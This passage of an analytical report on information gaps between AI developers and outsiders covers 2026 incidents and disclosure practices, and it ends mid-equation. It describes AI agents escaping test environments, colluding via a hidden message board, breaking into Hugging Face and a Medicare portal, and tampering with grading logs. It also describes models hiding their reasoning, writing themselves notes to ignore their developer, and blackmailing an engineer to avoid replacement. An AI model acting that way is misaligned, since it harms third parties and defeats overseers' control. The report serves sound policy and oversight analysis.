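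Anthropic gave up more by delaying for six weeks. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei points out in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. No rival had to delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

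Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic still gave up little by delaying. Only Anthropic knew the original start date and will decide when its safety work is good enough to resume. In October, it had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month, listing it as a business risk. It kept releasing products, including new versions of its top models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. Smaller research projects also continued.

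Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay or whether it cost Anthropic's owners anything. A major stock index was adding the company that day, forcing some funds to buy the shares, and investors could have read about the delay weeks earlier. The October filing helps Anthropic's case, because a company that lies in such a document risks legal penalties. Even Tech Trenches believes that something was postponed.

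The delay is small relative to the pace of the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had before. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei also claimed a larger sacrifice in October, writing that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead.

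Tech Trenches goes too far in saying that nobody else could audit the calendar. METR's evaluators have access similar to that of employees, although Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the access falls short of what Anthropic promised. If they can see the training schedule, they could report when Anthropic planned to start training, when it actually started, and how much related research went on in between.

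## Do developers know much that outsiders do not?

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems. For most of these incidents, public records show when it happened, when the developer noticed and when everyone else found out. The dates show roughly how long developers knew before outsiders did. In several cases this lead was shorter than one might expect, because the developers hadn't noticed what was in their own records.

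### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, although its staff had been seeing signs of trouble for seven weeks. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The August dates come partly from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

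| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training leave one another messages on an internal server and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents taking a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the server | OpenAI's incident responders |
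| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents did it | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the events of May and June in its conference talk | The public |
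| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish reports | The public |

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials because its attacker had used them.

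For at least four days, then, Hugging Face knew more about the attack than OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker. But its servers held no record of the earlier alerts at OpenAI, or of the messages that agents had been leaving one another since May.

OpenAI's longest lead over the public was on those early signs. One of its teams saw the messages and the unauthorised internet access around 26 May, 71 days before the public heard about them. But OpenAI says that in early July even the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If a regulator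 had asked those leaders in June whether agents were escaping from their tests, they could have honestly given the wrong answer.

### Noticing an incident and reporting it

Other incidents show the same two delays, one before the developer notices and another before it tells anyone.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to a public website | October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September |
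| Anthropic's models enter real systems in three cases | From April | Probably late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents enter an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 24 September |
| An OpenAI agent gets round limits on its internet access during training | 20 September | Within minutes | Within a week |

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that the review found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from badly configured tests and entered real systems without authorisation. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. If it learned of them only from the review, it knew for less than two weeks before telling the public. But the oldest case dated from April, so Anthropic had evidence of a break-in for about three months without looking at it.

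The Australian case is worse for the developer. OpenAI's agents entered a portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June and reached files that were not public. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public two weeks later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* says OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency that runs the portal, counting from the day of the access. Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out, and the remaining 10 to 40 passed afterwards. Only the second period was a delay in disclosing what it knew, but OpenAI is also responsible for the first, since the agents and the logs were its own.

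On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models hid mistakes, made up missing data, tried to use other people's leaked access keys and passed messages between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. In one case a model had written itself instructions to ignore its developer, and OpenAI found 27 notes of this kind. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six cases in the previous six months, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025, eleven months before the announcement. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI did not notice that case until the spring.

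Sam Altman has admitted that OpenAI's disclosure was slower than the company would have liked. He said staff had to make sense of "petabytes of agent activity logs" and work with the organisations affected. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so his explanation is reasonable, but he was also conceding that OpenAI had a great deal of evidence that none of its staff had read. A law requiring developers to report what they know would not cover that evidence, although a law giving inspectors access to the logs might.

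OpenAI now promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, go on a slower track. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case. Waiting makes sense in such cases because announcing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it invites more attacks. But outsiders may wait longest for news of incidents that affected them, although OpenAI says it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends.

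The incident of 20 September shows that the delays can be much shorter. An alert went off within 15 minutes, and a staff member responded three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI told the public within a week.

The average of these delays is not a reliable estimate of the usual gap, because the table can include only incidents that somebody has disclosed. Incidents that a developer has kept to itself or never noticed are missing, and their delays are still growing.

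### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. The incidents included models escaping from test environments, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring, and many had not become public.

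The sources, who were unnamed, said that in some of the tests the companies were deliberately trying to make models misbehave, that some of the models' attempts had failed, and that most incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Mother Jones, Anews (*Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026) and other outlets repeated the figure, but they took it from Axios and so add no independent support.

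The total is hard to interpret without the number of test runs, which Mills' sources put at hundreds of thousands or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, they would be 10% of 200,000 runs but only 1% of two million. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is more informative about a single behaviour. It reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on a set of tasks that it could not solve any other way. Because the card describes the tasks, readers can see that the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

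The number shows that there were more incidents than the public knew about, not that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex", as Mills wrote. The same sources described the incidents as comparable to those that OpenAI had just disclosed. If so, outsiders already knew roughly what kinds of misbehaviour to expect, but not how common each kind was, how serious the worst cases were, or whether the rates were rising. A regulator would need that information to decide how strict a rule should be. OpenAI's six reports don't supply it, and *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) quotes the company's warning that readers shouldn't take the six as a guide to how often such incidents happen.

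The statement that most incidents had no known harm is also weaker than it sounds. In July the intrusion into the Medicare portal had no known harm because OpenAI had not yet discovered the intrusion. Investigators may find that nearly all of the tens of thousands of incidents were trivial, but if one in a thousand of 20,000 had affected somebody outside the companies, that would be 20 cases. A few days before the Axios report, Albanese said that agents had accessed information without authorisation in "dozens" of cases. His estimate is compatible with the much larger total because he was counting something narrower.

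### Models that nobody outside can buy

A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Outsiders who tested OpenAI's products could not have encountered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, was also involved, but with weaker safeguards than the public version has.

After the attack OpenAI measured how often a model tried to take over computer systems during the same hacking test. It found that the tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is good news for people who use ChatGPT. It also means that an outsider who tests the product can easily miss what the company's researchers would see. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in $n$ runs is

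$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 10% of runs inside the company and 0.1% of runs in the product. A researcher inside the company has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 runs, while an outsider has a 39% chance in 500 runs. The 10% figure is invented, but any reduction of this size has a similar effect.

In November more than two dozen sources told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems,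 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

An Anthropic spokesperson did not dispute that there was a danger, and told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company's reply included test results, and neither did the sources' accounts. Worried employees are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so the article is poor evidence of how common the worry is. It is better evidence that people with access to the models disagree about whether the models are safe, which outsiders can't settle from published documents. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

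Outsiders can judge an unreleased model's abilities more easily than its behaviour. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic presented with the help of an unreleased Claude model. One of OpenAI's unreleased models helped to prove hundreds of other results. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, but nobody can check whether a model misled the people monitoring it without seeing what they saw.

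### What outsiders have found for themselves

The Hugging Face attack became public because agents left traces on a computer that OpenAI did not own. Another incident became public the same way, though nobody had reported a break-in. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. They had found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

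OpenAI also said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It published its framework eleven days later. The researchers had uncovered the incident using only a public website, and may have hastened a change in the company's policy.

This kind of investigation works only if an agent leaves the developer's systems. The researchers could not have found models that invented data during training, or agents that passed messages on an internal server, because those incidents left no trace outside. Even when there is a trace, somebody has to look in the right place. Anyone can read a public edit history, but usually only the owner of a hacked server can read its logs.

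Outside testers with some access find more. Before the Hugging Face attack, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder. Anyone who followed METR's work in the spring had reason to expect that agents would sometimes break out of tests to cheat. But outsiders had no warning that this was happening on a large scale at OpenAI, or that staff there had already dealt with two alerts.

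Researchers can also study open-weight models, which give them white-box access without anybody's permission. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these models are only months behind the best private ones. A government that wants to know whether AI can help a novice make a dangerous virus could learn a good deal by testing an open-weight model and assuming that the leading companies have better ones.

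How much better depends on the total lag, which includes the time that developers keep new models to themselves. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the best public models, and those are three months behind the best unreleased ones. In February Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of these tasks triples every year, then over nine months it grows by a factor of

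$$3^{9/12} \approx 2.3.$$

On these assumptions, a tester using the best open-weight model would see agents complete tasks less than half as long as agents could complete inside a leading company. The test results would give a useful lower limit on what the companies' models can do, but a regulator relying on them could still misjudge an ability that appears suddenly or matters only above some threshold.

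Open-weight models are a much poorer substitute for evidence about how a particular private model behaves. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was trained while OpenAI's agents were using their unauthorised message board, and OpenAI reported in August that it had inadvertently trained the models responsible to cheat and to communicate with one another. An open-weight model from another developer, with a different training history, might be just as good at hacking but never behave this way, so studying it could not have shown a researcher what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

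### The terms on which outsiders investigate

Independent researchers needed access to OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved. OpenAI admitted two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and that agents had spent days trying to trick the software that scored their test, including by attempting to tamper with its logs.

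OpenAI could remove material before publication, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in places they mark in the report.

OpenAI also influenced what the investigators looked at. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, notes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and the investigation concentrated on those days. It mostly did not cover what the team saw while on call in late June or the staff who noticed the message board in May. Readers therefore rely on OpenAI's account for much of what its employees knew before the attack. That account is embarrassing enough to be credible, but no independent party has published a full check of it.

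Six days was also short for the amount of material. The investigators used AI models to help them read it. One of them later wrote, in a post that The Code archived, that the investigators had no strong reason to think those models would sabotage the work. He thought they had worked out the overall story and had a fairly good picture of the agents' reasoning on some important points. He also expected investigations like this to get harder.

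In September Amodei and Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By the end of November, Anthropic had partly kept the promise with METR's team, and OpenAI with its four assessors, though Mowshowitz considers both arrangements weaker than the pledges. Neither company is obliged, by law or otherwise, to let the evaluators stay.

Evaluators who stay for months could find problems that a six-day team would miss, because they can notice them before anyone has defined an incident to study. They would still need access to the right records. In May the evidence at OpenAI consisted of one team's observations, which had not reached the leaders who needed them, so an evaluator who talked only to those leaders would not have learned about them. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones,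 or at least review the company's own investigation. With such a log, an evaluator at OpenAI could have read about the message board six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

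## Do developers publish the good news and keep the bad?

A developer that tests a model learns the result before anyone else and usually has some choice about whether to publish it. If it publishes only the reassuring results, the public will think its models are safer than they are. Economists have long studied sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. At first they concluded, optimistically, that buyers should infer bad news from a seller's silence.

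### Why silence should be impossible to keep up

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose every developer has tested its model and knows its safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe). A developer can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one. Buyers know that every developer has a score. They can't tell the silent developers apart, so they assume each has the average score of the silent group.

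If nobody published, buyers would assume that every developer had scored 0.5. Developers that had scored above 0.5 would therefore do better by publishing. Those still silent would then average 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. The average of the rest would fall to 0.125, and so on until only the very worst had any reason to stay silent. Buyers who understood this would assume that a silent developer had scored very badly, and governments wouldn't need to require disclosure.

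Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if a company may have nothing to publish. Suppose that only a share $q$ of developers have tested their models, and that the others can't prove they haven't. A developer with a bad score can now hide among those with no score at all. If tested developers stay silent whenever they score below some cut-off $t$, the average safety of all the silent developers is

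$$\frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + qt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q)+qt}.$$

The first term in the numerator comes from untested developers, whose models are average, and the second from tested developers with something to hide. A developer that scored exactly $t$ must gain nothing either way, so this average has to equal $t$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

| Developers that have tested | Score below which they stay silent | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
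|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | almost none | – |

When half of developers have tested, most of those that publish no score are hiding nothing, so buyers can't fairly assume the worst. When 90% have tested, about two-thirds of the silent developers are hiding a bad score, but buyers still can't be sure that any particular one is.

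This suggests a simple remedy, which is to tell outsiders which tests a developer has run. They would then know when it was withholding a result, and the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described would return. But the developer might respond by running fewer tests.

A real developer runs hundreds of tests, and outsiders know about only some of them. They expect a leading company to check whether its model helps with biological weapons, so they would notice if a system card left this out. Few would notice a missing study of how agents behave during training. The theory therefore predicts that developers will be more candid about standard tests than about unusual ones.

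It also assumes that publishing doesn't hurt the developer and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Publishing can expose trade secrets or invite lawsuits, so even a safe developer may keep quiet. People are also often too trusting. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player knew a number and could reveal it to another player, who had to guess it. Players often hid unfavourable numbers, and the guessers weren't suspicious enough of their silence.

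### What system cards leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They used a checklist of what an outsider needs to know to interpret such tests. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. For example, no company gave a sample question, fully described how it had prompted the model, or named a result that would have changed its conclusion.

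Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look less capable than it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, the comparison favors Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version.

OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. But SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended format when OpenAI wrote its report, and OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test. The checklist, whose lead author was McCaslin, didn't exist yet either. These gaps may have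 come more from the lack of a common standard than from a wish to hide bad news.

Critics also object to what developers conclude from the results they do publish. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies often report high scores on dangerous skills without explaining why they still consider the model safe. *New website analyzing AI companies model evals* uses OpenAI's o3 report as its main example. In that report, o3 did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It didn't explain how it reached that conclusion.

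OpenAI published the worrying scores, and its critics relied on them, so this isn't selective disclosure in the usual sense. But OpenAI left out the reasoning behind its conclusion. A regulator could have seen from the o3 report that the conclusion needed more support, but would have been reassured by reading the conclusion alone.

Outsiders cannot check some claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, point to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests behind its safety claims. The researchers chose this example because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure so far.

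They want NeurIPS, the AI conference, to let researchers keep dangerous material private if independent reviewers can inspect it in confidence. If confidential review is impossible, a paper could mention the result but not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. This rule fits the theory of Grossman and Milgrom, who assumed that a seller couldn't lie about its score. A safety claim that nobody can check gives buyers little more information than silence does.

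Outside evaluators also leave out important information. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they tell the public about their main models. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

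The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions, added companies, including xAI, which scored 14, and changed how they collected the information. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the facts themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, which may explain part of Mistral's 37-point drop.

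Some of the decline was real, because a few companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently answer most of the questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask for such information, and it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

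The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether they withhold bad news, but it does show where selective disclosure would be easiest. Most companies published test results but gave little detail about their methods, and none adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A company that had found a large overlap would have a good reason not to report it, since it would cast doubt on the company's scores. Readers can't tell whether a silent company found a large overlap or never checked, which is the situation Dye described.

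### Quiet changes to safety promises

The most direct evidence on whether developers publish good news and withhold bad news comes from their safety frameworks, which describe how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. When developers revise a framework, they usually publish an account of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) checked how much of each revision that account disclosed.

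Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. He traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. He compared each commitment in the old text with its counterpart in the new one, and also looked for additions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, who had to act, how firm the duty was or what followed from a bad test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but renumbering a section did not.

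He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. In the eight revisions that came with an account, such a reader would not have known this for 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. This strict measure includes 134 changes that the developer had mentioned only vaguely, for instance by saying that it had revised its safeguards without saying how. His lenient measure, which counts only changes that the account didn't point to at all, gives 30%.

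| Kind of change | Number | Not fully identified by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 130 (70%) |
| New commitment | 151 | 94 (62%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |

Developers were therefore more likely to leave out changes that weakened their commitments than changes that strengthened them. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the next version it kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned the change. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research. It dropped the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

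Anthropic was the most open developer, but it was also an example of the problem. It published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes. In its account, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening some of its commitments, but didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

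Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them elsewhere. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48%. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because some new commitments may matter very little and a single removal can matter more than ten additions.

The 64% depends on which revisions Zhu left out and on what he counted. He left out xAI's four revisions, for which the company published no account, and counting their 88 changes as unannounced would raise the figure to 71%. He also left out Anthropic's marked-up revisions, in which a reader could see every change. When he counted sections of the documents instead of single commitments, the strict figure fell to 49%.

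The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model made the first pass through the 710 commitments, and Zhu, who had designed the study, reviewed the doubtful cases. No one else coded them independently. He had the same model repeat the work and gave a sample of 50 cases to two other Claude models. Their codes often differed from his on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, with agreement below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their codes matched his 94% of the time on whether the account had pointed to the change at all, so the lenient 30% is more dependable than the strict 64%. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, but Zhu has released his data so that others can repeat the coding with people or other models.

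The difference between weakenings and strengthenings looks more reliable. It appeared in seven of the eight revisions, although in some it was tiny. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, at least seven would have gone this way about 3.5% of the time.

Zhu doesn't claim that anyone meant to deceive. The people who write these accounts may simply be proudest of what they added. The developers didn't hide the changes, since anyone could compare the two versions, but hardly anyone does. A legislator who relies on the announcements will therefore get too favourable a picture.

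Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework. The strict figure was 60% for the three revisions before then and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. A developer can still justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction.

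### What staff and evaluators may say

Employees could make it harder for a company to withhold results, because if one of them reveals that it has run a test, outsiders know there is a result to ask for. For some years OpenAI made this risky. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and not to disclose that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose company shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the terms. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise.

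The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they wrote that companies knew a great deal about their systems' risks but had "only weak obligations" to share what they knew with governments. They said broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from raising concerns, and whistleblower laws weren't enough because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks weren't yet regulated.

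Such fears persist. According to Formosa Deportiva, Mikita Balesni, one of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputes his account of why it dismissed him.

In April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. The company replied that it was committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

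The same employee said that Google DeepMind had also blocked a paper on security flaws in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that the company had blocked papers on security flaws. If the employee was right, the company had reasons beyond protecting its own product, since the second paper would have embarrassed a competitor, but the public still lost two papers about the safety of widely used models.

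In December Wired, citing four people who knew about the matter, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues that his team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. A spokesperson said the team did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

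Both reports depend largely on unnamed sources, and outsiders haven't seen the missing papers. A company can also have good reasons for rejecting a paper, such as weak methods. To show that a company selects papers by their results, outsiders would need a list of everything its researchers submitted for approval, including the papers it approved, and only the company has that list.

Developers have sought similar control over outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for strict control over what evaluators published. Its sources said the companies feared trade secrets would leak to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all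 its discussions. Its agreement with METR lets METR publish without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

The terms OpenAI agreed to in November still leave it some influence over what evaluators can find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI will choose which employees can talk to Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, and may withhold information for reasons including security and intellectual property. Another assessor, Transluce, can see only the models and documents that OpenAI approves in advance. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article draws its account of the terms mainly from the companies' own announcements. An evaluator who is free to publish everything may still publish a flattering report if the developer chose what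 to show.

### Bad news that developers have published

Developers do publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that, in a fictional office scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. No outsider had discovered this, and Anthropic could have left it out without anyone noticing.

Several companies also admitted in 2025 that their tests couldn't rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies released the models with extra safeguards. A company that says its model may be dangerous has to pay for the safeguards and explain itself if they fail. But outsiders expected these companies to run such tests, so silence would have looked suspicious, and the theory predicts that companies will disclose bad news in that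 situation.

The theory explains the blackmail result less well, since nobody was waiting for that test. Perhaps Anthropic's researchers wanted others to study the problem. A critic who thinks alarm is good for business would say the frightening result also made the model sound impressive. Either way, it is hard to argue that developers withhold every result that looks bad.

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 are weaker counter-examples. OpenAI calls its new reporting system voluntary, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, but both companies came forward only after other incidents had become public.

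A few examples of developers publishing bad news or blocking papers can't show how often they do either. Medical researchers faced the same problem with drug trials, and many countries now require companies to register a trial before it starts, so anyone can count the registered trials that never reported a result. If AI developers registered their main safety tests in advance, outsiders could count the tests that went unreported.

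## Why a developer might choose not to find out

Registering safety tests in advance would help outsiders notice when a developer hides results, but not when it never plans a test. A developer that hasn't looked for a danger can truthfully tell a regulator that it knows of none.

Sociologists call research "undone science" when affected groups or outside experts want it but nobody with the means carries it out. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) explains this partly by money. Research is expensive, and the governments and companies that pay for most of it tend to favour their own interests. This is only a tendency, because funders disagree with one another and scientists can do some work without them. Testing a frontier AI model, however, also requires access to it, so if the developer doesn't run a test, there may be nobody else who can.

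Undone science can arise without anyone being at fault, but the sociologist Linsey McGoey writes about "strategic ignorance", in which people create or exploit gaps in knowledge to avoid responsibility. One form is strategic non-collection, which means choosing not to gather data because having the results could be damaging.

### Four reasons a result may be missing

Someone who asks a developer for a safety result and gets nothing usually can't tell which of these things has happened:

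| What happened | What the company's files contain | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test and withheld the result | The result | Disclosure |
| The developer avoided the test | Perhaps a proposal that a manager turned down | A duty to test, or an outsider with access |
| Nobody at the developer thought of the test | Nothing | People with different experience |
| Nobody yet knows how to run the test | Perhaps some failed attempts | Research and time |

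A developer practises strategic non-collection only if it avoids a test on purpose, but this can be hard to tell apart from not thinking of the test. George Eads and Peter Reuter studied nine manufacturers and found that when several departments share a product's design, managers may wrongly assume that another department has checked its safety.

Companies can also exaggerate how hard a test would be. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, distinguishes "preventable" uncertainty, which a reasonable amount of testing would remove, from "trans-scientific" uncertainty, which no practical experiment could remove. For example, suppose a chemical gives cancer to one animal in a million. The chance that $n$ exposed animals all escape is

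$$(1-10^{-6})^n,$$

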